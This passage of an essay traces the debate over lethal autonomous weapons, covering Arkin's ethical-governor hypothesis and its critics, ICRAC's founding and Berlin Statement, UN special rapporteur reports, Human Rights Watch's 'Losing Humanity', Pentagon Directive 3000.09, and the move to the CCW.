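| Unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
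| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

The fall in hitting and kicking could have been chance, but the other three changes were too large to be chance. The study had no untrained comparison group, so something other than the training may have caused the improvement. Warner and colleagues think this unlikely, because misconduct normally rises the longer soldiers are deployed. A bigger problem is that soldiers whose officers had just told them how to behave may have become less willing to admit to misconduct.

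Arkin thought training could not solve the problem. He argued that it was unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained", and that war crimes had persisted despite better laws and training. Training may never eliminate war crimes, but Arkin only required robots to behave better than soldiers, so it would be inconsistent to reject training because it leaves soldiers imperfect.

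Software that can recognise civilians well enough to control a robot could also warn a soldier who is about to shoot a civilian. Arkin's slides list such advisory systems as an open research question. The fair comparison is therefore between an autonomous robot and a well-trained person with the same sensors and software, perhaps operating the weapon from a safe distance.

Arkin's best reply is that battles are becoming too fast for people to make sound decisions, so a warning might come too late. This is convincing for missile defence, but less so for patrols or house searches. It also partly conflicts with his first reason, that a robot can risk waiting. If a robot has a working radio link and time to take a second look, it often has time to consult a person.

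### Cleaner wars, but more of them

If robots halve the number of civilians who die in each war, but the governments that own them then start more than twice as many wars of the same size, more civilians die in total. If robots reduce civilian deaths per war by 25%, a one-third rise in the number of wars would bring the total back to where it started.

Fleischman thinks this is the danger in Arkin's project, which he criticizes for reducing killing "in retail by making more likely killing in wholesale". His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He believes confidence in superior technology made American leaders more willing to fight, and he asks why Arkin worried so much more about soldiers' crimes than about the decision to send them to Iraq. Most respondents to Arkin's own survey for the Army also expected robots to make wars easier to start.

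In his essay on the plight of the noncombatant, Arkin mentions this objection and says that he has answered it elsewhere. He adds that peace is always better than war, and that his argument applies only once human restraint has failed. This does not answer the objection that robots would make restraint fail more often. A stronger reply is that any weapon that keeps a country's soldiers safe has this effect, including the cruise missiles and remotely controlled drones that many states already own. The relevant number is how many extra wars autonomy would cause, which may be small, though nobody has a good estimate of it.

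### Is obeying the law enough?

Ryan Tonkens, one of the two philosophers who made the "blank check" proposal, replied to Arkin in 2012. He questioned whether a machine that follows rules would meet the ethical standard Arkin appealed to. Arkin wrote that robots might treat people "more humanely" than soldiers do, but the improvement he proposed was in obedience to the laws of war. Fleischman objects that being humane means feeling compassion, which these robots would not feel.

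Arkin could give up the word and keep the hypothesis. His 2014 slides come close by defining the goal as better "legal and ethical compliance" with humanitarian law. This version is clearer and easier to test, but it is a smaller claim, because lawful attacks can kill civilians too. Soldiers who sometimes break the law, but often hold their fire when they could legally shoot, might kill fewer civilians than a robot that never breaks it. Arkin treats better compliance as equivalent to saving civilian lives, but it would be safer to measure the two separately. The governor's rule against firing without an obligation would reduce the difference, but only if commanders wrote few obligations.

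Peter Asaro's objection would stand even if robots saved lives. In a 2012 paper that Fleischman quotes, Asaro argues that people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined, "in each and every case", that the attack is legitimate. He thinks applying distinction and proportionality requires human judgment. He had earlier described the rules of war as a "hodge-podge" whose main value is that they make people think about the ethics of their actions. On this view, even if a robot always reached the right answer, using it would leave out the thinking that the rules were meant to produce.

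Asaro's position is hard to hold if robots would kill far fewer civilians than soldiers would. Suppose soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and robots would kill 60. Following Asaro's rule would then mean 40 more deaths, and the civilians at risk might reasonably prefer the robots. Arkin thought such a difference could create a moral duty to use robots, and compared this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities should use precision-guided bombs. Asaro's supporters could answer that people accept similar trade-offs elsewhere. For example, many would want a human jury to decide whether to convict a defendant, even if a machine made fewer mistakes.

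The philosopher John Sullins, who in 2010 had compared Arkin's claims with the evidence about soldiers, was torn between these positions. In a 2013 paper, he wrote that if anyone built a robot with superior moral reasoning, or a governor that worked, it would be immoral not to use it. But he thought the moral case for a ban depended on whether people have a right not to be targeted by a robotic weapon. He could not settle that question, and suggested that caution favoured a ban until somebody did.

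### An "ethical smoke-screen"?

Fleischman, a computer scientist at Villanova University, goes further than most critics and calls research on the governor itself immoral, an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes killer robots look legitimate. He says engineers should refuse to take part, following the example of David Parnas, a software engineer who withdrew from the American "Star Wars" missile defence project in 1985 and published his reasons.

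Part of the argument is that the governor cannot work. Fleischman cites Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who say that such a program would need a complete description of every relevant moral rule and every relevant fact. He also cites Englert and colleagues, who construct an artificial case in which one option is clearly better but no algorithm can always identify it. These results count against a perfect robot, but Arkin never promised one. Soldiers also lack complete descriptions and can't solve problems that no algorithm can solve.

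The claim about legitimacy is more plausible, and it resembles Sharkey's earlier warning that ethics research could serve as cover. Fleischman suspects that the research soothes the consciences of people who depend on military funding, but he gives no evidence about anyone's motives. If Arkin was right that somebody would build these weapons anyway, refusing to do the research would have left them with fewer safeguards, but if he was wrong, his work may have made the weapons more likely.

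### A moratorium instead of a ban

Arkin did not think armies should use such robots yet. In his 2013 essay, he supported a United Nations investigator's call for a moratorium until the technology met international standards. After that, he wanted armies to introduce it gradually.

He thought a ban was premature because nobody had yet done the research to find out whether robots could protect civilians better. He also doubted that anyone could enforce one, and noted that the Pope had banned the crossbow in 1139. Still, he wrote that he would not oppose removing such weapons from the battlefield if international society decided to. He said he had told campaigners that a moratorium would serve them better than a ban, although he found even a moratorium hard to imagine.

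A moratorium and a ban would have the same effect in the short term, but Arkin would lift the moratorium once robots had shown that they could meet the standards, while someone who agreed with Asaro would have no reason to lift a ban, whatever the robots could do. Arkin's proposal therefore needs a test, and it leaves open who would decide what counts as passing.

In his 2017 essay for UNODA, Arkin gave the same six reasons for expecting robots to do better than soldiers, but said ethical autonomy was in the very early stages of basic research. He thought its use in battle was probably "a decade or two away", or roughly 2027 to 2037.

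### What would test the hypothesis?

A good test would send three groups on the same realistic missions: ordinary soldiers, well-trained soldiers with the best sensors and decision aids, and autonomous robots. Actors would play civilians, fighters and people trying to surrender, and some would try to fool the robots. Judges who did not know which group had made each decision would count the unlawful attacks and the civilians "killed".

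The test would have to be large, because serious mistakes are rare. If soldiers wrongly shot a civilian in one encounter out of 100 and robots in one out of 200, each group would need about 4,700 encounters to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. With error rates ten times lower, each would need about 47,000. Simulations could provide this many encounters more easily than field exercises, but soldiers who know nobody is shooting at them may behave better than they would in battle.

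Combat records would be more realistic than exercises but harder to interpret. An army would probably send its robots where there were few civilians, so they could have a better record than soldiers even if their judgment was worse. Sullins hoped that declassified reports on two decades of drone use would eventually settle the matter. But those drones mostly had human operators, so the reports would be better evidence about remote control than about autonomy. Neither exercises nor combat records would show whether robots made wars more frequent.

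None of the projects that Arkin reviewed in 2017 compared a robot's decisions with a soldier's. They included simulated care of elderly people, an experiment with two small humanoid robots, and underwater vehicles that stayed out of forbidden areas. DARPA's ASIMOV programme, which had no listed results by January 2026, could supply a good benchmark, but this would test Arkin's hypothesis only if soldiers were tested on it too.

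## Why was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control founded?

Even if Arkin's robots behaved better than soldiers in every battle, they could still make wars more frequent or start a war that no government had chosen. Much of the founding programme of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) dealt with these dangers. Sharkey and Sparrow set up the committee in September 2009 with Peter Asaro and Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund.

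Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013), in *Armed military robots*, recall that the committee's four founders had read each other's papers and found that they shared many concerns. They met in Sheffield for two days, with one of them joining electronically. All the American armed services had included autonomous weapons in their plans since the early 2000s, but governments had not begun to discuss these weapons with one another. Fleming (2009), in *Campaign asks for international treaty to limit war robots*, reports Sharkey's count of close to 50 countries that already had military robots or were trying to get them.

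### What each founder brought

Sharkey had worked for about 15 years on robots that learn, and turned to robot ethics in 2005, according to the University of Sheffield's *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He was also good at getting publicity. Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reported a month before the meeting that he courted the press because armies were using unmanned vehicles to kill as well as to watch. Asaro had degrees in computer science and philosophy, and wrote about robots and just war theory. Sparrow contributed the argument about responsibility, and had also published a 2009 paper on arms control for robots.

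Altmann knew the most about treaties. In the interview *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, Altmann (2010) described 25 years of research for disarmament, including work on sensors to check whether states were keeping an agreement. He also studied preventive arms control, which means limiting a weapon before armies come to rely on it. Researchers using this method assess whether a new technology would weaken existing treaties and law, make rival states more likely to attack each other, or endanger people and the environment even in peacetime. If so, states should consider banning its development and testing as well as its use, as they have done with biological weapons. Altmann had already studied military uses of microsystems and nanotechnology in this way, and both studies had led him to armed robots, some of them very small.

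### The mission statement

ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) calls on the international community to start discussing an arms control regime urgently, and lists five matters to consider:

1. Armed robots, whether autonomous or remotely controlled, might lower the threshold of armed conflict by making governments readier to fight.
2. States might ban the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous systems, because machines "should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". Sharkey's doubts about recognising civilians support this ban, as do Sparrow's argument about responsibility and Asaro's view that a human must judge each attack.
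3. States might limit the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems, and stop each other from deploying them in threatening positions. Sparrow's 2009 paper had proposed something similar. These limits would have applied to weapons already in service, such as the Predator, so they would have cost the United States the most.
4. States might ban nuclear weapons on unmanned systems. Altmann feared that such systems would undermine nuclear treaties. One treaty then in force banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and a state that built a nuclear drone with the same range could claim that it was not a missile.
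5. States might ban robot weapons in space. Almost any weapon in space would be unmanned, so this comes close to a ban on all space weapons. Such weapons could destroy the satellites that warn of a nuclear attack, and a state that suddenly lost those satellites might assume that an attack had begun.

Of the five items, only the ban on autonomous weapons depends much on how well robots would follow the laws of war. Perfect software would resolve Sharkey's objection to these weapons, but not Sparrow's or Asaro's. The other four mostly concern stability between states. Altmann accepted in the interview that if robots one day consistently outperformed soldiers, the laws of war might require armies to use them. He therefore needed other reasons to limit them, and stability was the main one.

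### How a war could start by accident

Suppose two rival states each patrol their own side of a strait with 100 armed drones. Each drone has an 80% chance of destroying an enemy drone it shoots at. The side that fires first destroys about 80 of the other side's drones. The 20 survivors fire back and destroy about 16, so the attacker has 84 drones left and the defender has 20. Even if neither state wants a war, both have a strong reason to program their drones to fire at the first sign of an attack.

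Now suppose each drone mistakes something harmless, such as a flash of sunlight, for a missile launch once in every 10,000 hours of flight. With 200 drones in the air around the clock, the fleets would produce a false alarm about every two days. An officer with a few minutes to check could dismiss most of them. But if the drones respond by themselves within a second, a single false alarm could start both fleets shooting before anyone in either capital knew about it.

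These figures are invented, but they show why obeying the laws of war would not solve the problem. The drones shoot only at other drones, which are military objects with nobody inside. They kill no civilians, and if the rules of engagement required them to respond to an attack, Arkin's governor could approve every shot. Better sensors would reduce false alarms, but firing first would still be an advantage. Altmann later developed the argument with the political scientist Frank Sauer in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*.

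Piloted aircraft and missiles can also tempt states to shoot first, so the case against robots depends on how much they would increase that temptation. A government that has lost only machines might find it easier to stop fighting than one that has lost pilots. In 2009 the founders could not point to a war that had started this way. But preventive arms control is meant for dangers that have not happened yet, and an accidental war between nuclear powers could be bad enough to justify precautions even if it were unlikely.

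### The Berlin workshop

ICRAC held its first large meeting in Berlin from 20 to 22 September 2010, with support from the German Foundation for Peace Research and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. According to the German foundation's announcement, *Arms Control for Robots* (Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung, 2010), the organisers planned to invite most of the scholars who had written on the subject, as well as military researchers and planners, the Red Cross, and a few politicians and campaigners. Government officials were among those who attended, according to a New York Times report quoted by ICRAC.

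The Berlin Statement, adopted by majority vote, went further than the founders' statement from Sheffield. The founders had asked states to consider banning armed autonomous robots, whereas the Berlin Statement called for a treaty banning them, along with robotic space weapons and new kinds of nuclear-armed robots. It also proposed limits on the range, payload and endurance of remotely controlled weapons and on the number each state could have, as well as restrictions on armed robots below a minimum size.

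The statement also listed decisions that machines should not make: to kill or injure a person, to start combat between military units, or to start a war. The rule about military units would cover the two drone fleets over the strait, even though nobody is inside them. The drafters allowed exceptions, which would probably cover a ship's Phalanx gun, where armies had long used automation or where it was clearly necessary to protect people from an immediate threat.

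The drafters rejected the objection they expected from armies, that robots must fire by themselves to survive and win. They accepted that their rule might make robots less effective, especially against each other, and welcomed the prospect. This makes sense as arms control because two slower fleets of robots are less likely to start a war by accident.

The statement acknowledges that participants disagreed about its wording and about ethics, policy and political strategy. Some could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for. The twenty-one people who signed also wanted different things. Altmann favoured banning all new armed unmanned vehicles, including remotely controlled ones. The statement called only for limits on remotely controlled vehicles, because the United States and Britain were already using them and were unlikely to give them up. Altmann and colleagues report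 that two other signers, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, later suggested starting with an order from the American president, since a treaty would be very hard to negotiate.

Another signer, Armin Krishnan, had argued in 2009 that even a ban on autonomous weapons would not work, partly because inspectors would need access to the robots' software. Inspectors can count drones and measure their size, but a software change could make a remotely controlled drone autonomous after they leave. At the workshop, Asaro proposed that armies record the sensor, communication and control data from every attack, so that the Red Cross could check afterwards whether a person had ordered it. This could work without revealing the software, but armies would have to hand over records of their own attacks, and the check would come too late to stop an accidental war.

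Ten of the signers worked in Germany, five in the United States, four in Britain, and one each in the Netherlands and Australia. None worked in Russia, China or Israel, although a treaty would have needed all three to be effective.

### "Fruitcake profs"

Parts of the press treated the committee as a joke. Popular Science's *No Nuke-Wielding Bots in Space, Pleads New Robot Arms Control Committee* (2009) suggested that characters from "Battlestar Galactica" and "Terminator" might agree with it. The blog BotJunkie called the committee "Well Intentioned But Kinda Ridiculous". Sharkey wrote a reply, which ICRAC recommends on its website. The Register's *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* made fun of the Berlin meeting, Sparrow's writing on male pregnancy and Asaro's documentary about robots and love.

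The Register also suggested that without drones, armies would return to piloted bombers that killed more people, and it noted that humans had made the decisions that destroyed Dresden. This argument resembles Arkin's comparison between robots and soldiers. But the Berlin Statement proposed limits on remotely controlled drones, not a complete ban, and pointing to human cruelty doesn't address the worry about accidental wars.

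Michael Codner of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, made a more serious objection when New Scientist reported the founding. He agreed that it would be hard to keep users responsible for unpredictable robots. But he thought such robots were some way off, and that ethics and law had time to adapt. Altmann's approach implied that states should agree on limits while the weapons were still some way off, because they would be less willing to do so once their armies depended on them.

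Sharkey probably invited some of the mockery by writing articles with titles like "March of the killer robots", which made his argument easy to confuse with science fiction. But the articles also drew attention to a subject that few people outside the armed forces were discussing.

### What the committee could do

ICRAC had no money or votes to offer governments and no power to inspect weapons. Altmann said in 2010 that few governments had responded and most robotics and AI researchers had not yet taken up the problem. But conference organisers, including military ones, regularly invited members to speak. In May 2010, for example, Altmann gave a talk in London on the dangers of armed robots and ways to limit them. British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010) summarises the talk.

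The members could also do technical work that a treaty would need, such as finding gaps in existing agreements. Altmann checked which robots these agreements covered. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe defined combat aircraft without mentioning a pilot, so it already applied to armed drones. But it counted only battle tanks weighing at least 16.5 tonnes and other heavily armed combat vehicles weighing at least 6 tonnes, so a state could build any number of lighter armed ground robots.

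By 2013 ICRAC had 26 experts, and Sharkey had spoken to senior officers in 26 countries, according to the University of Sheffield. The university also quotes Philip Alston, a former United Nations investigator, who called Sharkey's work "highly influential" in international efforts on the subject. The university wrote its account to show the impact of its research, so it had reason to choose flattering testimony. Still, Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012, and later that year they and other organisations agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The larger organisations had campaigning experience that ICRAC, a committee of academics, lacked.

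In May 2014, after 87 countries had attended a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the committee had fulfilled the first part of its mission. This was fair, since the committee had called for a discussion in its mission statement and governments were now having one. But the announcement repeated only two of the original five items, the lower threshold for war and the ban on autonomous weapons, and left out remotely controlled weapons, nuclear arms and space. The Geneva meeting was also narrower than the discussion ICRAC had asked for, because it covered only autonomous weapons.

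### A narrower ban

By 2025 ICRAC no longer asked for a ban on every armed autonomous system. In *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, Asaro (2025) told governments on ICRAC's behalf that machines could be allowed to select and attack objects that are military by nature, such as military vehicles and installations, if regulations ensured that humans could safely supervise them. He said the machines should never target people, or civilian objects that an army was using. The Navy engineer John Canning had earlier made a similar proposal, that robots should attack weapons but not the people using them.

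Asaro argued that targeting a person makes killing a goal in itself, whereas an attack on a tank aims to remove a threat, even if it kills the crew. The distinction matters for human dignity as Asaro understands it, but it does little for stability between states, because machines that attacked tanks, warships or radar stations by mistake could draw two states into a war.

ICRAC also addressed this danger on the same day. In *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, Asaro (2025) warned that a sensor error or a false sign of attack could start a war or make one worse, and that leaders who overestimated their weapons might attack first. Human supervision could make the two statements consistent, but only if the supervisor had time to intervene. In the strait, a person watching 100 drones that respond within a second would not have enough time.

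The second statement also criticised the reliability of AI, including systems that generate false information. More reliable AI could weaken that criticism without removing the advantage of shooting first. Matthew Bolton, another member, urged governments at the same consultations to consider the security of people and the natural environment as well as strategic stability.

In August 2026, ICRAC still listed the statements from May 2025 as its newest. That November, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that a United Nations conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Seventeen years after the Sheffield meeting, governments were still discussing whether to negotiate. The mandate would not have covered remotely controlled weapons.

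## How did killer robots reach the United Nations?

Philip Alston, a law professor, was the first United Nations official to take up the subject, which he came to through drones. He was the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who reports on unlawful killings by governments. In August 2010 he sent the General Assembly a report that criticised American drone strikes and then discussed robotic weapons for about ten pages. Alston wrote that human rights groups had left the weapons "almost entirely unexamined". He thought this was partly because much of the research was secret or highly technical, and partly because the subject sounded like an Asimov novel or a Terminator film.

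Some specialists had examined them, and Alston relied on their work. He cited Arkin's book, the Navy study by Lin and colleagues, and articles by Sharkey, Sparrow and Asaro. He took the case for robots largely from Arkin. He countered this with the argument that nobody would clearly be responsible for what a fully autonomous robot did, so the whole system of accountability would break down. This is close to Sparrow's argument, but Alston gave no source for it, and he cited two of Sparrow's later works instead of "Killer Robots".

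Alston turned the philosophers' question about responsibility into several legal ones. If a robot unlawfully killed civilians, who would be responsible: the programmer, the officials who approved the software, or a soldier who could have stepped in but did not? How closely must a person supervise a robot to be responsible for it? He also raised a practical problem that the philosophers had mostly passed over. Some unmanned weapons kept no records, so a soldier could blame the machine and nobody could check the claim. States have a duty to investigate unlawful killings, and Alston wanted every robotic weapon to make those investigations easier.

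Alston recommended that the Secretary-General bring together officials, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to consider safety standards, testing before deployment, and recording devices. He said the group could also discuss whether lethal force should ever be fully automated. He did not propose a ban or even a pause, so he was closer to the Navy's researchers than to ICRAC, which had already called for talks on a ban. Three years later, his successor was still asking for an expert group.

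### "Losing Humanity"

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published "Losing Humanity". They called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. They counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter, as when one person watches dozens of aircraft or has no time to override a decision to fire.

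In the report, Human Rights Watch took Arkin's governor seriously as a proposal and acknowledged that Arkin thought it too early to tell whether it would work. Its objection concerned what the software would have to recognise. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, a frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a robot might detect one person running towards it and two people with weapons.

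Human Rights Watch concluded that no technical fix could give a robot this kind of understanding. This prediction covered all future technology, and progress in AI has since made it less plausible. The narrower claim that the robots of 2012 lacked such understanding was much easier to defend.

The report also used Arkin's own survey as evidence for a ban. Under the Martens Clause, which dates from an 1899 treaty, "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" still protect people where no treaty covers a case. To show what the public conscience might dictate, Human Rights Watch cited the finding that more than half of respondents rejected the taking of life by an autonomous robot. A survey of volunteers was weak evidence of what the public thought, and Human Rights Watch admitted that the results were only descriptive.

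The chapter on accountability follows Matthias and Sparrow closely. It uses Matthias's phrase "responsibility gap", quotes Sparrow on why it would be unfair to blame programmers, and repeats the comparison with child soldiers in a note. But Human Rights Watch made two changes:

- It added the manufacturer to the list of people who might be to blame. Companies that warn a buyer about a weapon's risks are rarely punished for how the buyer uses it, and a poor and displaced victim of war could hardly sue a company in a foreign country.
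- It gave different reasons for caring about the gap. Accountability deters future crimes and gives victims some sense of retribution. Sparrow's premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible appears only in a note, as something that "some scholars have gone so far as to say".

Lawyers and governments could accept the new reasons without accepting Sparrow's view of what soldiers owe their enemies, but these reasons made the argument depend more on consequences. Human Rights Watch also conceded that a commander who recklessly sent out a robot she knew to be dangerous would probably be guilty under existing law, which makes the responsibility gap smaller.

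The academics' influence on this report is well documented. Human Rights Watch cited Sharkey throughout and thanked him in the acknowledgments for a technical review. In a letter that the University of Sheffield quotes, the director of its arms division later called his work "hugely influential" in the report. Human Rights Watch also thanked Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, for encouraging it to take up the subject.

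### What the Pentagon's directive allowed

Two days later, on 21 November, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced.

The central rule in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive did not define "appropriate", so an officer might exercise judgment by approving each shot, or only by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. Developers had to test hardware and software rigorously, and senior officials had to review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before any unit received them. Supervised weapons that defended a crewed ship or base against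 sudden attack were exempt from this review if they did not select people as targets.

The directive did not ban any kind of autonomous weapon. A robot that hunted people by itself would need approval from senior officials, but they were free to give it. The rules also did not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or weapons for use in cyberspace. Mark Gubrud, a member of ICRAC, wrote that the directive looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of the call for a ban. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, also remarked that the Pentagon had released the directive quietly, just as news of "Losing Humanity" was spreading.

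The directive is unlikely to have been a reply to that report, which came out only two days earlier, because the Pentagon could not have written and cleared a policy for the whole department in that time. Publicity might have affected when officials released the directive, but there is no good evidence for that. The two documents also have little in common beyond their subject, since Human Rights Watch wanted to stop the weapons and the Pentagon wanted to manage them.

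Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, approved a new version of the directive that took effect on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the phrase about appropriate human judgment and made it clearer which weapons need senior review. An official told reporters that it was "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website. In its announcement, the department added that weapons using AI must follow its ethical principles for AI. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguities in the 2012 version, and that the directive still made it easier to develop and buy such weapons.

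The 2023 version of the directive seems to have still been in force in July 2026, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating its definitions. By then the pressure to move faster was growing, and in June the president had told the armed forces to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In a speech at the end of September, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become one of the military's twelve top-level commands (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). By 2 December, a memo had set deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so a defence secretary who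 found it too slow could change it without a vote in Congress.

### The campaign and the call for a pause

Human Rights Watch, ICRAC and their allies launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on 23 April 2013. Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) reports that the campaign had more than twenty member organisations from ten countries, and shows Williams and Sharkey together at the launch. Several members had been central to the campaign against landmines.

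Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who had succeeded Alston as special rapporteur, had dated his own report two weeks before the launch, so the launch cannot explain what he wrote. Much of it reflects the academic debate. He had discussed the subject with experts at meetings in October 2012 and February 2013, and he cited Arkin, Sharkey, Asaro, Sparrow, Lin and "Losing Humanity" in his notes. He also cited Schmitt's reply to Human Rights Watch, which defended the weapons' legality.

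This time "Killer Robots" was among the sources. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, considered whether programmers, manufacturers, commanders or political leaders could fairly answer for a robot, and warned of a "responsibility vacuum" if none of them could. He wrote that if the nature of a weapon makes responsibility impossible, its use should be considered unethical and unlawful. This is Sparrow's second premise, extended from ethics to law. Heyns also repeated Sparrow's comparison with killing "vermin", which he took from a later essay.

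But Heyns thought the responsibility vacuum might be avoidable. He suggested that armies might assign responsibility in advance, an idea for which he cited Arkin, or divide it among several people. They could also fit robots with recorders and review the footage after every killing. He treated Sparrow's requirement that someone be responsible for a killing as one that a weapon might meet, whereas Sparrow thought sufficiently autonomous weapons never could.

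Asaro's argument was perhaps more useful to a human rights investigator. He wanted a human to judge each attack, and he held that any killing a machine decides on is arbitrary. International human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, so if Asaro was right, better software could not make the weapons lawful. Heyns called the question of principle "an overriding consideration" because, if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence can justify it.

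He also answered Arkin's comparison between robots and soldiers. Soldiers sometimes break the law, but they can also show mercy that it does not demand. An army that replaced them with machines built only to obey the law would lose the mercy along with the violations. This is a fair reply to the case for robots that merely obey the law, though it leaves open which loss would be larger.

Heyns asked every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robots, until states had agreed on an international framework. The moratorium did not cover basic research, so Arkin could have continued his work in simulation. Heyns put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to use the weapons. He also proposed a panel of experts that would report within a year. He praised the American directive as "a form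 of moratorium" and hoped other states would build on it. This praise was generous, because the directive let officials approve the weapons whenever they saw fit.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) urged states to adopt the moratorium, although it wanted a permanent ban. Arkin, who opposed a ban, also supported the moratorium. Both could support it because Heyns had left open what would happen when it ended.

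States discussed the report at the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 30 May 2013, when Heyns warned of "mechanical slaughter". In *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, the British disarmament group Article 36 described this as the first time that states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. Twenty countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain, spoke for up to three minutes each, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus*. A special rapporteur can only make recommendations, so the states did not have to act on the report.

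In April 2013 Sharkey briefed about twenty members of the British Parliament. The chair of the group that invited him wrote, in another of the University of Sheffield's letters, that his research had led a colleague to call a debate in the House of Commons on 17 June. Sharkey evidently helped bring about the debate, but this did not change the government's policy, since the chair described the group in the same letter as still pressing for a moratorium.

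### The case for waiting

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, made the main case against a ban in "Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers" (2012). They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps. An army might first automate an aircraft's navigation, then its defences against missiles, then parts of its targeting, and each step would look like a modest improvement on the last. Many of the components would also have civilian uses. A treaty would therefore have to define which steps were forbidden when there was no obvious place to draw the line, and before anyone knew what the finished weapons would be like.

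Like Arkin, Anderson and Waxman thought a ban might lead to more civilian deaths if robots turned out to be better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants. They wanted norms to develop along with the technology. States would set standards for their own weapons, review and test those weapons, and explain publicly what they were doing, so that good practice could spread and perhaps become law.

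They replied that the worry about easier wars would also count against smart bombs and high-altitude air strikes. Paul Robinson, a professor at the University of Ottawa, made the same point about remotely controlled drones in *Jury Still Out on Killer Robots* (2012), a response to "Losing Humanity". He gave Human Rights Watch one and a half points out of three, including a full point for its argument about accountability, but thought it premature to say that the case for a ban had succeeded.

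Heyns agreed with Anderson and Waxman that the weapons would develop gradually and that clear lines were hard to find. He rejected their comparison with smart bombs because he saw a difference between reducing the risk to one side's soldiers and removing those soldiers from the war. This distinction may not separate autonomous weapons from remotely controlled drones, and Heyns thought robots would take an existing problem to its extreme.

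The deeper disagreement was about when to regulate. Heyns cited David Collingridge's argument that early on, nobody knows enough about any new technology's effects to regulate it well, but by the time the effects are clear, too many people have invested in it to control it easily. Anderson and Waxman worried more about writing bad rules too soon, while Heyns and the Campaign worried about acting too late. Heyns's proposed moratorium was meant to avoid both mistakes, since states could lift it once they knew more, but it would also have slowed the testing they might have learned from.

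Directive 3000.09 set one state's standards for its own weapons, which it could revise as the weapons changed. This was close to what Anderson and Waxman wanted. *Pentagon Directive on "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (Wittes, 2012) introduced the directive to Lawfare blog readers as relevant to a subject that the two professors and Human Rights Watch had been discussing, but this does not show that the professors influenced the Pentagon. The directive also shows the main weakness of the professors' approach. Such norms bind only the states that adopt them, and those states can loosen them when they become inconvenient.

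### Why the talks went to Geneva's arms-control forum

Governments moved the subject from the Human Rights Council to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members meet in Geneva to discuss weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The main text of the 1980 convention bans no weapons. The restrictions are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few other things. To restrict autonomous weapons, the members would have to negotiate a new protocol, and each state chooses which protocols to accept.

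States agreed a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, which was an encouraging precedent because armies had not yet come to depend on the weapon. *Ethical and IHL issues in military robotics* (Sharkey, 2013), a set of slides for a conference that January, already lists the CCW as a possible route, with blinding lasers as the example. Governments sent the subject there ten months later, but this does not show that Sharkey persuaded them.

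The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. A state that dislikes a proposal can let it through by staying silent. The convention had 117 members in 2013, and a single objection could stop the other 116 from negotiating a ban there. The rule had an advantage for the Campaign, because the United States, Russia, China and Israel were all members and might join talks where they could not be outvoted, but it also gave each of them a veto. States that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions had eventually gone outside the CCW to write their own treaties, which most of the leading military powers never joined.

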